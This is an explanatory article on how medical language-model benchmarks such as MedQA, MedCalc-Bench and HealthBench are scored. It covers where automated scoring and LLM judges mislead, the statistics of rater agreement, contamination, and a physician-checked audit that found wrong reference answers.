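# Medical benchmarks for language models: when automated scoring misleads and what physician review adds

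## How medical language models are tested and scored

A medical benchmark is a fixed set of clinical tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers and companies use benchmarks to compare how well large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, do tasks like answering exam questions, calculating kidney function from a patient's notes, or advising a parent whose child has a fever. Software usually scores the answers, either by comparing each one with a stored correct answer (the reference answer) or by passing it to a second language model (an LLM judge) for grading. This makes it practical to test many models on thousands of questions, but it also means that no physician reads most of the answers.

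*When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an answer with a safe instruction and a version of it with a hundredfold error in the dose. The same LLM judge graded both against the same criteria and gave them indistinguishable scores, though a physician would reject the second at once. For the same study, a panel of doctors, medical students and other clinicians reviewed nine pairs of answers with dosage errors. In all 18 of their ratings, they judged that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or management.

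### Three formats

Multiple choice is the simplest format to score. Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, built the benchmark MedQA from medical licensing exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. One question describes a 27-year-old man with three days of pain on urination, recent unprotected sex, white cells in the urine and a negative urine culture. The options are the bacteria that cause chlamydia, tuberculosis and syphilis, plus the autoimmune disease lupus. The answer key lists chlamydia. A program checks whether the model picked that option, and the score is the share of questions it got right. The English test set has 1,273 questions with four options each, so random guessing scores about 25%. The best system of 2020 scored 36.7%. Models now do well on such exams, as Ye, Dineen and colleagues note in *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels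 of Autonomy* (2025).

Scoring answers against a key ignores the model's reasoning. *Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a case in which a model reached the correct answer through flawed reasoning and would have earned full marks. For *MedGuideX* (2026), two physicians compared explanations from a small medical model and from GPT-5.0 on 30 cases that both had diagnosed correctly. The physicians saw differences in the quality of the reasoning, although an answer key would have scored the two models equally on every case.

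The second format asks for a computed value. Khandekar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *MedCalc-Bench*, collected 1,047 cases for 55 calculators that clinicians commonly use. The model reads a patient note, picks out the values it needs, applies the right formula or checklist and returns a result. Checklist scores and dates have to match the reference answer exactly. For laboratory values, physical measurements and dose conversions, the program accepts anything within 5%:

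|model's answer − reference answer| ≤ 0.05 × |reference answer|

If the reference answer is 60, both 57 and 63 pass. The margin allows for rounding, but it can also let through an answer that is close only by chance, after a wrong formula or a misread value. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *From Scores to Steps*, tried to find out how often that happens. They gave credit only if the formula, the extracted values, the arithmetic and the final answer were all correct, with an LLM judge checking each step. Changing the scoring rule lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on the same task by 19 points, from 62.7% to 43.6%. Reasoning errors may not explain the whole drop, because they also tightened the tolerance on the arithmetic, to ±0.005 for an answer with two decimal places.

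Free text is the hardest format to score, and it is also the closest to how people use these systems. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations. Each comes with a rubric that physicians wrote: a list of criteria worth between −10 and +10 points. An LLM judge, GPT-4.1 in the standard setup, reads the model's reply and decides for one criterion at a time whether the reply meets it. The score is then

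points for the criteria met ÷ total positive points available

In an invented example, a parent asks about a feverish child. The rubric gives 8 points for naming the warning signs that need urgent care and 4 for asking the child's age, and it subtracts 8 for recommending aspirin, which can cause a dangerous condition called Reye's syndrome in children. A reply that does all three scores (8 + 4 − 8) ÷ 12, or 0.33. If the rubric had no aspirin line, the same reply would get a perfect score of 12 ÷ 12, even though the judge applied the remaining criteria correctly.

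### Why software does the scoring

Physicians could read the answers themselves, but their time is scarce and expensive. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of patient-record summaries in which physicians took about 10 minutes to rate a summary and an LLM judge took 22 seconds. In another study, three clinicians checked 13,290 statements drawn from accounts of 100 patients' hospital stays, which took 1,618 hours, or about seven minutes of clinician time per statement. Farrow and colleagues spent 631 dollars in model fees to grade more than 9,000 answers on HealthBench. At ten minutes per answer, physicians would have needed about 1,500 hours.

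A program can match multiple-choice answers to a key at almost no cost, so scoring them doesn't require an LLM judge. Free-text answers are harder to score because they have no key, and two good replies to the same patient may share hardly a sentence. Earlier software measured how closely the wording of an answer resembled a reference text, but Li, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* that such measures miss medical correctness. For example, "take 5 mg daily" and "take 50 mg daily" differ in a single word. An LLM judge can in principle respond to the difference in meaning, and it can also rate completeness or safety. Li and colleagues found 134 healthcare studies published between January 2023 and February 2026 that used an LLM judge.

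A typical judge receives the question, the answer and either a reference answer or a rubric, and returns a structured rating. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) describes this arrangement and adds that the judge must also be checked against physicians because it is part of the measuring instrument, a step that is easy to skip in practice.

### From a score to a conclusion

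A score supports a conclusion about a model only if the questions suit the clinical use, the reference answers are correct, the criteria capture what matters, the judge applies those criteria reliably, and there are enough cases. Strength in one of these areas does not make up for weakness in another.

A benchmark score can be accurate and still measure the wrong ability if the questions are unsuitable. Psychologists say a test has construct validity when it measures what its users want to know about. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025) compared popular medical benchmarks with real clinical data and reported significant gaps. For example, in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, Krohn-Grimberghe (2026) supplied the calculator's specification along with each MedCalc-Bench question, and the accuracy of two models, GLM-4.6V and GLM-4.7,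 rose from about 52% to between 81% and 85%. Many of the earlier errors were therefore failures to remember formulas, which hardly matter in a product that can look them up. Some questions are unsuitable for any purpose. For *Medmarks* (2026), a practising physician read samples from common benchmarks and found a MedQA item that refers to a missing summary.

When a reference answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, and any model that makes the same mistake as the key gets credit. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026) notes that audits have found many faulty labels in MedCalc-Bench.

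Scoring criteria determine which errors count. The 5% margin and the rubric without its aspirin line both leave a real error unpenalized. Criteria can also be too narrow. If a rubric requires one particular phrase, a physician-quality answer that gives the same advice in other words will lose points.

An LLM judge can make mistakes even with good criteria. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), the evidence on how well LLM judges match physicians varies by task and criterion. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) finds that leading models, given only a published rubric, often align poorly with physicians and disagree with one another. Farrow and colleagues ran the same judge on two different days over 1,921 pairs of answers, each containing an original answer and a copy with a planted error. The verdict on which answer scored higher, or whether they tied, changed between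 runs in 13% of pairs, but the share of pairs in which the original scored higher barely moved, from 30.1% to 31.2%. Random errors mostly cancel out over many cases, but a consistent preference for long answers, or for answers from a related model, does not.

A score based on too few cases depends heavily on chance, and even a large benchmark can have categories with few cases. MedCalc-Bench has 1,047 cases but only 40 on dose conversion. In the original 2024 tests, with one worked example in the prompt, GPT-4 got 15 of those 40 right and Llama 3-70B got 9, so a difference of only six cases produced a gap of 15 percentage points.

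### Level, ranking and fitness for use

People draw three kinds of conclusions from benchmark scores: how well a model performs ("this model answers 80% of these questions correctly"), how it ranks against others ("model A is better than model B"), and, most ambitiously, whether it is fit for some clinical use. Arguments about whether a benchmark is "broken" often go unresolved because people have different conclusions in mind, and a scoring error can invalidate one without affecting another.

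If one reference answer in ten is wrong, at random, two models that truly answer 90% and 80% of questions correctly will score about 81% and 72%, ignoring lucky matches with the wrong answers. Their scores are eight or nine points too low, but their ranking is unchanged. If a judge's preferences in style add three points to a model that is truly 80% correct and take three from one that is 82% correct, the scores become 83% and 79%. The average of the two scores is still correct, but the less accurate model ranks first.

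Scoring errors can distort rankings if they affect some models more than others, and there is some evidence that they do. Farrow and colleagues planted errors in HealthBench answers from o3, a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2025, and from OpenBioLLM-70B, a medical model from 2024. They then compared each original answer with its altered version. The planted error lowered the score in about 31% of these pairs for o3 and 47% for OpenBioLLM-70B. Part of the reason seems to be that o3 writes much longer answers, and errors in longer answers lower the score less often. This difference cannot plausibly explain why o3 came out ahead, since its original score was 0.61 and OpenBioLLM-70B's was 0.19, but it might explain the order of two models that are a point or two apart.

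Showing that a system is fit for use requires a different kind of evidence. Ye and colleagues sort medical systems into four levels of autonomy: those that give general information, those that extract and summarise records, those that recommend a decision about a patient, and those that prepare actions, such as a test order, for a clinician to approve. An exam benchmark is a quick check on factual knowledge for the first two. It provides almost no evidence about whether a system that recommends treatment holds back when it should, or how it fits into a clinic's routine. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025) includes this gap in its checklist for benchmark makers. A benchmark earns full marks on that item only if it has some evidence linking scores to clinical performance, such as a small validation study. A purely theoretical discussion earns half. Low scores can also mislead. For example, a poor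 closed-book score on MedCalc-Bench is weak evidence against a product with a built-in calculator.

### The statistics of agreement

Much of the evidence on automated scoring consists of comparisons between a judge and physicians, whose ratings serve as the reference standard. A handful of statistics recur. Most of them come out of one small table. Suppose that physicians and an LLM judge each sort the same 100 answers into safe and unsafe:

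| | Judge: unsafe | Judge: safe |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians: unsafe | 6 | 4 |
| Physicians: safe | 2 | 88 |

Percentage agreement is the share of answers on which the two give the same verdict. Here it is (6 + 88) ÷ 100, or 94%. That is only four points higher than the 90% a judge would reach by marking every answer "safe".

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

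κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The physicians mark 10% of answers unsafe and the judge marks 8%. If both assigned labels at random at those rates, they would agree 0.10 × 0.08 + 0.90 × 0.92 = 83.6% of the time. Their actual agreement is 94%, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.836) ÷ (1 − 0.836), or 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. A judge that always answers "safe" has a kappa of 0.

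Kappa can also be low when raters seldom disagree, if nearly all the answers belong in one category. In Farrow and colleagues' study, human reviewers agreed on 84% of the pairs with a plainly wrong fact or instruction, yet a version of kappa designed for changing raters was only 0.29, because 87% of all the ratings were "yes". It is safer to read percent agreement and kappa together.

Sensitivity is the share of truly unsafe answers that the judge catches, which here is 6 of 10, or 60%. It is often the first number to look at in a safety check, and it cannot be worked out from the 94% agreement alone.

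Precision is the share of the judge's alarms that are correct (6 of 8, or 75%). F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 ÷ (0.75 + 0.60), or 0.67. It excludes the 88 answers that both sides call safe, so a large number of easy cases cannot inflate it.

Intraclass correlation is used for numerical ratings, such as marks from 1 to 5. It estimates how much of the variation in marks comes from real differences between the answers rather than differences between the raters. If a physician gives three answers 2, 3 and 4 and the judge gives them 3, 4 and 5, the ordinary correlation is 1. The intraclass correlation for absolute agreement is only 0.67, because the judge always marks one point higher. Another version ignores constant differences and would give 1 here, so it matters which one a paper reports. For the record summaries mentioned above, Genovese and colleagues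 cite an intraclass correlation of about 0.82 between clinicians and a judge running on OpenAI's o3-mini.

A confidence interval shows how far an estimate could be off because of which cases happened to be sampled. A model that scores 80% on MedQA's 1,273 English test questions has a 95% interval of roughly 78% to 82%. With 100 questions, the same score would have an interval of about 72% to 88%. The judge's sensitivity of 60% in the table is based on only ten unsafe answers, so its interval is about 31% to 83%.

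## Choosing test questions that match the clinical use

An evaluation should start with a written description of the intended use, before anyone looks at existing benchmarks or scores. It needs to cover who will use the system, what they will ask it to do, what information the system will have, and what could happen to a patient if it is wrong. Here are two invented examples:

| | Symptom advice for the public | Record summaries for a clinic |
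|---|---|---|
| User | An adult with no medical training, possibly frightened | A doctor with a few minutes before an appointment |
| Task | Help decide between staying home, booking a visit and calling an ambulance | Condense years of notes into one page |
| Information | Whatever the person thinks to mention | The whole record, with its contradictions and outdated entries |
| Harm if wrong | A missed emergency, or a needless trip to hospital | A missing allergy, or a stopped drug listed as current |

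A chatbot for patients and a tool that reads long medical records could have the same MedQA score, but a buyer would learn little from it about how well either product works. MedQA uses licensing exam questions, which present the important findings in one paragraph and offer four possible answers. A patient at home may leave out the most important finding, and in a long record the hard part is locating it.

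A clinician can check whether a benchmark samples the intended use by comparing a random selection of its items with the description. If 10 of 50 items match on user, task and information, the share of matching items in the whole benchmark is probably between 11% and 33%, so most of the score comes from items that don't match. If the benchmark is large, it may be worth finding all the matching items and scoring them separately. For hospital work, the clinician-validated task categories in *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) are a convenient starting point for the description's task entry.

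The fourth entry, harm, determines the mix of cases. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes a test of the consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Clinicians wrote 60 cases in 21 clinical areas, and the researchers ran each under 16 conditions, for 960 responses. The most dangerous failures were concentrated among the mildest and the most urgent cases. The tool under-triaged 52% of the true emergencies, recommending less urgent care than the patient needed. If emergencies made up 5% of a benchmark, that failure rate would lower the tool's total score by only 2.6 points. A test set for a symptom checker therefore needs many emergencies, scored separately. These should be distinct cases, because 16 versions of one case are much less informative than 16 different cases.

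Systems that act over several steps, such as ordering a test, reading the result and then ordering another, need a longer description. Ruhrberg Estévez and Kather (2026), in *How to benchmark medical AI agents*, argue that benchmarks for these systems should assess clinical reasoning, the safety of the process and the use of resources as well as the final output. An answer key that checks only the final diagnosis would give full marks to a system that ordered three unnecessary scans before reaching the right one.

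### The gap between exams and practice

Gong, Bang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, reviewed 39 medical benchmarks that appeared between 2017 and August 2025. They classed 21 as tests of knowledge, 15 as tests of practice and three as hybrids. They report scores of 84–90% for leading models on knowledge examinations, 45–69% on clinical competence and 40–50% on safety. They conclude that exam scores are misleading proxies for clinical competence and that autonomous deployment is not currently justifiable.

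That conclusion may well be right, but these figures support it only weakly. The range for clinical competence comes from three results. On DiagnosisArena, a set of difficult cases from medical journals, o3-mini got 45.8% of diagnoses right. On MedAgentBench, Claude 3.5 completed 69.7% of tasks in a simulated health record. On HealthBench, o3 earned 60% of the rubric points, which does not mean that 40% of its replies were wrong. The three results come from different models, and the percentages measure different things.

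The knowledge range has problems too. The review's table of best results lists 78.6% for GPT-4 on MedQA, which is below the headline range, while its introduction cites 96% for o1-preview on the same benchmark.

The benchmarks also differ in difficulty, and both people and models score lower on harder exams. Practising physicians averaged about 20% on the DiagnosisArena cases. o3-mini scored more than twice as high on this benchmark, which sets the bottom of the "clinical competence" range.

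Gong and colleagues report a gap of 39 to 45 percentage points between knowledge and practice. This is the distance from each end of the knowledge range (84% and 90%) to the bottom of the practice range (45%). The gap is only 15 to 21 points if measured to the top of the practice range (69%). Their sorting of benchmarks into the two groups is also debatable, since the practice group includes a set of questions from the Swedish medical licensing exam.

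The 40–50% range for safety rests on a single benchmark, the Clinical Safety-Effectiveness Dual-Track Benchmark (CSEDB), which scores answers to 2,069 open-ended questions on 17 safety indicators and 13 effectiveness indicators. The review's table gives the result as 54.7%, which is outside that range and is an average over six models. One specialised medical model, MedGPT, scored 91.2%, so the average is a poor guide to any particular product. Safety may still be a real weakness of current systems, but the 40–50% figure isn't good evidence of how large it is. UVA Research News' *Study Finds AI Still Falls Short on Safety* (2026) describes a newer study in which advanced models fell short on key measures of safety and trustworthiness.

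Gong and colleagues rate their certainty in comparisons across benchmarks as low and warn that the metrics are not directly comparable. Those cautions are hard to reconcile with their statement that the findings "definitively establish" the case against autonomous use.

A better way to measure the gap is to change one feature of the test while keeping the model and the cases the same. The review cites an experiment by Johri and colleagues that did this. Diagnostic accuracy was 82% when the model read a written case and 62.7% when it had to gather the same sort of information through conversation. Harder diseases can't explain this 19-point drop, which suggests that an exam score overstates how well a model will do when it has to take the history itself.

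### Whether exam rankings carry over

A buyer choosing between models may not care that exam scores are too high, as long as the best model on the exam is also the best in the clinic. To test this, Kim and Yoon (2025), in *Questioning Our Questions*, collected 702 results for 85 models from 168 studies of clinical performance published between January 2023 and January 2025. For each clinical task, they compared how the models ranked with how they ranked on standard benchmarks, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

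MedQA tracked clinical performance best, with a correlation of 0.59. Medical benchmarks agreed with one another more closely than that, at about 0.79 on average. The MedQA figure also varied a great deal with the kind of task:

| Clinical task | Correlation with MedQA | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 0.80 | 5 |
| Clinical knowledge | 0.70 | 25 |
| Diagnosis | 0.70 | 26 |
| Answering patients | 0.52 | 7 |
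| Overall management | 0.48 | 14 |
| Information extraction | 0.28 | 13 |

The last row applies to the record-summary product in the earlier example, and a correlation of 0.28 is close to useless for choosing a model. The treatment figure is based on only five tasks, so it is less reassuring than it looks.

MedQA's lead is less impressive because two benchmarks with no medical content also correlated with clinical performance in the same data: GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, at 0.54, and HumanEval, a test of writing computer code, at 0.52. Much of MedQA's correlation therefore seems to reflect general ability, since models that are good at most things tend to be good at clinical tasks too. Measuring general ability helps to tell a weak model from a strong one, but it helps much less when comparing two strong models.

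The "clinical performance" in this analysis is also more like exam performance than the phrase suggests. Two thirds of the results came from multiple-choice questions, and 39% came from quizzes or board examinations. MedQA scores had a correlation of 0.76 with performance on tasks drawn from board examinations and 0.54 with performance on tasks based on clinical vignettes, so the exam-like tasks probably raise the overall correlation.

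Other features of the data may lower the correlation. The study tasks compared only 3.6 models on average. With three models, the rank correlation has only four possible values (1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1), and a small error in one model's score can swap two models' ranks. Kim and Yoon also had to estimate about 42% of the medical benchmark scores statistically because nobody had published them. The 0.59 figure is therefore a rough estimate. The ordering of the tasks is more believable because it fits the exam's content, which includes questions about diagnosis and treatment but no long records to search.

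The studies predate reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The correlations could differ for these models, and if most of them score near the top of MedQA, their scores will be too close together to rank them well.

### Adding the user

None of these comparisons includes the person who will use the system. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) included such users in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They randomly assigned 1,298 members of the British public to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever source they would normally use at home. Each participant read a description of a medical situation, then named the conditions that might explain it and chose a course of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance.

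When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants who worked with the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group. Some participants described the scenario to the model incompletely, and others did not pick out the correct suggestion from the wrong ones it gave them.

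A cheaper design replaces the participants with a second language model that plays the patient. Bean and colleagues also tried this, and the simulated patients identified relevant conditions about 61% of the time, far more often than the real participants did. Simulated patients tend to report symptoms clearly and take in everything they read. Evaluations that rely on them can therefore miss the failures that real users cause, so passing one is poor evidence that the public will get good advice.

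All three models in the study date from 2024. Newer models may well do better, for instance by asking more questions before they answer, but confirming this would require another test with people. A higher score for the model alone wouldn't show it, because the 2024 models already scored nearly 95% on identifying conditions when they worked alone.

Doctors can also fail to benefit. Gong and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' clinical reasoning, although GPT-4 did better by itself. If a tool is intended for doctors to use, the test has to compare doctors who have it with doctors who don't.

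### What answer options give away

A multiple-choice question includes the correct answer among its options, so a model can reach it by eliminating the others or by picking the one that sounds most like an exam answer. Questions about real patients don't come with a list of options, so it matters how much of a model's score depends on having one.

Singh, Alyakin and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Multiple-Choice Questions in Generative AI and Medical Education*, rewrote MedQA questions so that they made sense without the options. The accuracy of GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3-70B fell by an average of 39 percentage points. Human test-takers lost 22 points, so part of the drop is because recalling an answer is harder than recognising it. The researchers then kept the options and hid the entire question. GPT-4o still picked the right option 37% of the time, compared with 25% for random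 guessing, because something in the wording of the options gave answers away.

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) changed the correct option instead, replacing it with "None of the other answers" in 68 MedQA questions after a clinician had checked that the new version still worked. A test-taker who knows the medicine can rule out the other options and choose the replacement. Accuracy fell by amounts ranging from about 9 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 to 38 for Llama 3.3-70B, with o3-mini at 16. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost least, which is some evidence that newer systems depend less on familiar patterns. However, with only 68 questions, each one accounts for about 1.5 points. Models may also avoid "None of the other answers" simply because it is rarely correct in exams.

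Models can sometimes answer image-based questions from the text alone. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) removed the images from image-based questions published by the *New England Journal of Medicine*. GPT-5's accuracy fell from about 81% to 68%, so it could still answer most of the questions without seeing the scan or photograph. The original score is therefore a poor measure of how well it reads images.

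Newer models very likely do better than GPT-5 on the same questions, but their higher scores could come from better reading of the images or from better guessing without them. Running a new model with and without the images would separate the two. This takes little effort, and the result applies to the model that someone plans to use.

### Questions the model has already seen

Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, can also raise a model's score without improving its ability. MedQA has been public since 2020 and HealthBench since 2025, and developers train their models on huge collections of public text. Suppose a model can answer 70% of a benchmark's questions without having seen them, but has memorised the answers to a random fifth of the full set. It will score 0.20 × 100 + 0.80 × 70, or 76%. It will lead a rival that has the same ability but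 has memorised nothing by six points, even though it would be no more useful to patients.

Developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders mostly look for contamination indirectly, by altering questions and checking whether the score changes. Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, automated this with software agents that search for changes that make a model fail. They tested 16 models, the newest from June 2025, and used both MedQA and HealthBench to test robustness. Leading models had failure rates above 70% on HealthBench. Pan and colleagues suggest that high scores on the original benchmarks may reflect superficial memorisation.

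A model may fail an altered question because it memorised the original, but a model that never saw the original can also fail if the new version is harder or contains a misleading detail. The failure rate also comes from agents looking for weak points, so it does not estimate how often the model would fail on ordinary questions. The alterations also have to be medically believable. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a 2026 review, warns that the data in robustness tests often differ from routine clinical data in structure and completeness. A model's failure on an unrealistic note is weak evidence about its failures in a clinic.

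Cases that clinicians write after a model's release give clearer evidence of contamination, because the model cannot have trained on them. A much lower score on these cases than on public ones of similar difficulty suggests that the model trained on the public ones. Evaluators have to check that the difficulty is similar, for example by having the same physicians answer both sets. A hospital can also build a test set from its own records, which has the further advantage of matching its patients. It then has to keep the set private, including from developers who might train models on submitted questions.

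### Testing with pairs of notes

A hospital might want software that reads clinical notes and flags mistakes, such as a drug that doesn't fit the diagnosis. MEDEC, a benchmark of 3,848 clinical texts, tests this ability, and Gong and colleagues report a detection rate of 62% on it. But a model can flag many of the faulty notes without recognising the mistakes, by responding to something else in them, such as a complicated patient or a risky drug.

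Paired notes expose this. Each pair consists of a note with an error and a corrected version, and the model is given the two versions separately. It gets credit only if it flags the error in the first and marks the second as correct. A model that guesses at random with even odds on every note will get a quarter of the pairs right on average.

A model can have a moderate F1 score on the individual notes and still fall below that 25%. Take an invented set of 100 pairs:

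| Model's response to the pair | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Flags both notes | 55 |
| Flags only the faulty note | 15 |
| Flags only the corrected note | 5 |
| Flags neither | 25 |

The model flags 70 of the 100 faulty notes, so its sensitivity is 70%. It also flags 60 of the 100 corrected notes, so its precision is 70 ÷ 130, or 54%. The resulting F1 of 0.61 looks moderate, but the model classifies both notes correctly in only 15 of the 100 pairs, well below the 25 expected from coin flips.

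The coin does better than the model on pairs because its two answers are independent, so they differ half the time. The model gives both notes the same answer in 80 of the 100 pairs because it responds mainly to what the notes have in common. A model that flags every note would have an F1 of 0.67 and would get no pairs right.

A model can score below chance on pairs and still have some ability to detect errors. In the 20 pairs where the example model treated the notes differently, it chose the faulty one 15 times. If the test had shown it both notes together and asked which contained the error, it might have scored above the 50% expected from guessing. A hospital that wants to screen single notes needs the stricter test because it has no corrected copies for comparison. It should also look at the false alarm rate, since this model would interrupt staff about 60% of the time when a note was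 fine.

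## Checking the reference answers

A benchmark can ask suitable questions and still have wrong answers in its key. Physicians find errors even in exam questions, which examiners write and review. For *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024), Saab, Tu and colleagues at Google had US physicians recheck the MedQA test questions. About 7.4% lacked important information, had a wrong answer in the key or allowed more than one reasonable answer. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues rechecked MMLU, a broad exam benchmark that includes several medical subjects. They estimated that about 6.5% of its questions contain an error, and they found errors in 57% of the virology questions they examined.

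Flaws at that rate hardly mattered when the best system scored 36.7% on MedQA, but many of the remaining "mistakes" by models that score above 90% may be due to faults in the questions.

Error rates can be much higher when language models help to write the key. The most detailed evidence comes from an audit of MedCalc-Bench by Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*. (The lead author is not the Ye who sorted medical systems by level of autonomy.)

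### How MedCalc-Bench got its answers

The LACE score estimates a patient's risk of returning to hospital after discharge. Consider a man who was admitted as an emergency, stayed four days, has a comorbidity index of 2 and visited the emergency department twice in the past six months. He gets 4 points for the length of stay, 3 for the emergency admission, 2 for his other illnesses and 2 for the visits, for a total of 11. Misreading the note or using the wrong points table would give a different score.

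Khandekar and colleagues produced their reference answers in much the same way. GPT-3.5 matched patient notes to calculators, GPT-4 extracted the values, and a Python script for each calculator calculated the result. They found no suitable note for 21 of the 55 calculators, so they generated notes from a template or had people with a medical background write them.

Khandekar and colleagues wrote in their June 2024 preprint that "medical professionals" had checked GPT-4's extractions. In the published version, they specify that one person with a medical background did the checking, and they list this as a limitation. Two readers will nearly always copy the same sodium value from a note, but they may disagree about whether a patient's kidney trouble counts as renal disease.

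*ClinicalBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about hospital records, also started with 400 reference answers written by a language model, without any physician review. After a small pilot, its developers corrected the 54 answers with the most serious errors and used that partly corrected key for all their reported results. They plan a physician-validated version.

### Three kinds of wrong label

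One MedCalc-Bench note describes a 58-year-old man with diabetes who arrived at hospital short of breath, with very acidic blood and high ketones. The question asks for his albumin-corrected anion gap, which helps doctors to detect a build-up of acid:

corrected gap = sodium − (chloride + bicarbonate) + 2.5 × (4 − albumin)

The note gives no albumin value, so GPT-4 apparently used the haemoglobin of 17.1 g/dL instead, which is physiologically impossible for albumin. The script then computed 136 − (101 + 5) + 2.5 × (4 − 17.1) = −2.75, which became the reference answer. Without the albumin term, the anion gap is 30, which is very high and fits the rest of the note. A doctor who trusted the reference answer would see no sign of the acid.

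In other cases GPT-4 extracted the right facts, but the script applied a wrong rule. The Glasgow Coma Scale adds up points for eye opening, speech and movement to rate how conscious a patient is. The benchmark's script counted one value twice, so patients scored as more alert than they were. A mistake like this can affect every case that uses the calculator.

A third group of questions has no correct number. One asks for a woman's sodium level corrected for high blood sugar, but her blood sugar was 33 mg/dL, which is dangerously low. The correction accounts for high blood sugar drawing water into the bloodstream and diluting the sodium, so it doesn't apply to her. The script still turned her measured sodium of 141 into a reference answer of 139.392. With the 5% margin, a model would pass if it applied the formula or copied 141 from the note, but fail if it explained why the calculation makes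 no sense for this patient.

### The audit and the recomputation

Ye and colleagues first ran a preliminary check to see whether a larger effort was worthwhile. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, each of the 1,047 test cases along with the reference answer, the extracted values and the scoring logic. The model could search the web for the correct rule, and they told it to flag only clinically meaningful problems. They ran it five times per case and counted a reference answer as a likely error if at least four runs flagged it. They found 279 likely errors (26.6% of the test set) across 40 of the 55 calculators.

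A physician on the team then picked seven flagged cases from his own specialty and agreed with the criticism in all seven. This is encouraging, but seven out of seven is compatible with a true agreement rate as low as 59%. Because he looked only at flagged cases, his check does not measure how many errors the audit missed.

Next, Ye and colleagues had the same model recompute every answer without seeing the old one, since an auditor who sees an existing label may be inclined to accept it. Five copies of the model worked on each case, using only the note, the question, web search and a tool for running code. Each copy could also reply that the answer was unknown. The researchers accepted a new label if at least four copies agreed, and in some cases where three agreed and another came very close.

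| Result of the recomputation | Test cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| New label agrees with the original within 5% | 601 | 57.4% |
| New label differs by more than 5% | 220 | 21.0% |
| New label is "not computable" | 66 | 6.3% |
| The five copies did not agree, so no new label | 160 | 15.3% |

Adding the two middle rows gives 286 cases, or 27.3%. Ye and colleagues describe this as the minimum share of labels that are likely wrong or impossible to compute. They count the original labels of all 160 undecided cases as correct, although these cases are probably among the hardest in the set.

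The overall error rate could be somewhat below 27%, so "at least" is a little too strong. Some of the 286 new labels are wrong. Physicians later found that the original label was acceptable in a fifth of the disputed cases they reviewed. If that held for all 286, about 229 original labels would be wrong, or 22% of the test set. That figure excludes errors among the undecided cases and any that both methods missed, so the overall rate could also be well above 27%.

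The two automated estimates, 26.6% and 27.3%, are close, and Ye and colleagues take this as a sign that the result doesn't depend on one particular set-up. However, both come from Gemini 2.5 Pro. If that model misapplies a scoring rule, it can make the same mistake when auditing and when calculating, and all five copies can make it together. Agreement among the copies is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among five doctors working independently.

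An earlier re-examination of the same test set, which included a clinician's review, recommended removing only 10.3% of the cases. It otherwise accepted the original labels without recomputing them, so it would have missed many errors that look plausible.

### What the physicians found

Three physicians from the research team, who specialise in paediatric critical care, anaesthesiology and radiation oncology, reviewed 50 disputed cases. Each case went to one physician, who saw neither label. Ye and colleagues then compared both labels with the physician's answer. They counted a label as a match if it was within 5% of that answer, or within one point for whole-number scores below 20.

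The recomputed labels matched the physician's answer in 37 of the 50 cases (74%), and the original labels matched in 10 (20%). The 95% intervals are roughly 60% to 84% and 11% to 33%, so the difference is too large to attribute to chance, even with so few cases. On cases with numerical answers, the recomputed labels differed from the physician's figure by an average of 20.1%, compared with 72.7% for the original labels.

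Ye and colleagues selected these 50 cases because the original and new labels strongly disagreed, so 74% and 20% don't estimate the accuracy of either full set of labels. Both would have scored high on a set of easy cases. If, for illustration, both labels were right in 95% of the 601 cases where they agree, and their accuracy on the 286 disputed cases were the same as on the 50, the new labels would be right in about 88% of the 887 cases with new labels, and the original labels in about 71%. The new labels would still be much more accurate, but by 17 points instead of 54.

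Ye and colleagues make their own projection for the full test set. Assuming that the original labels are perfect in every case the recomputation didn't flag, they get an average percentage error of about 19.8% for the original labels and at most 9.3% for the new ones. These figures measure how far off the labels are on average, not the share of labels that are wrong. The argument also has a gap, because Ye and colleagues say the two labels are within 5% of each other in all 761 unflagged cases, but 160 of those are the undecided cases, which have no new label to compare.

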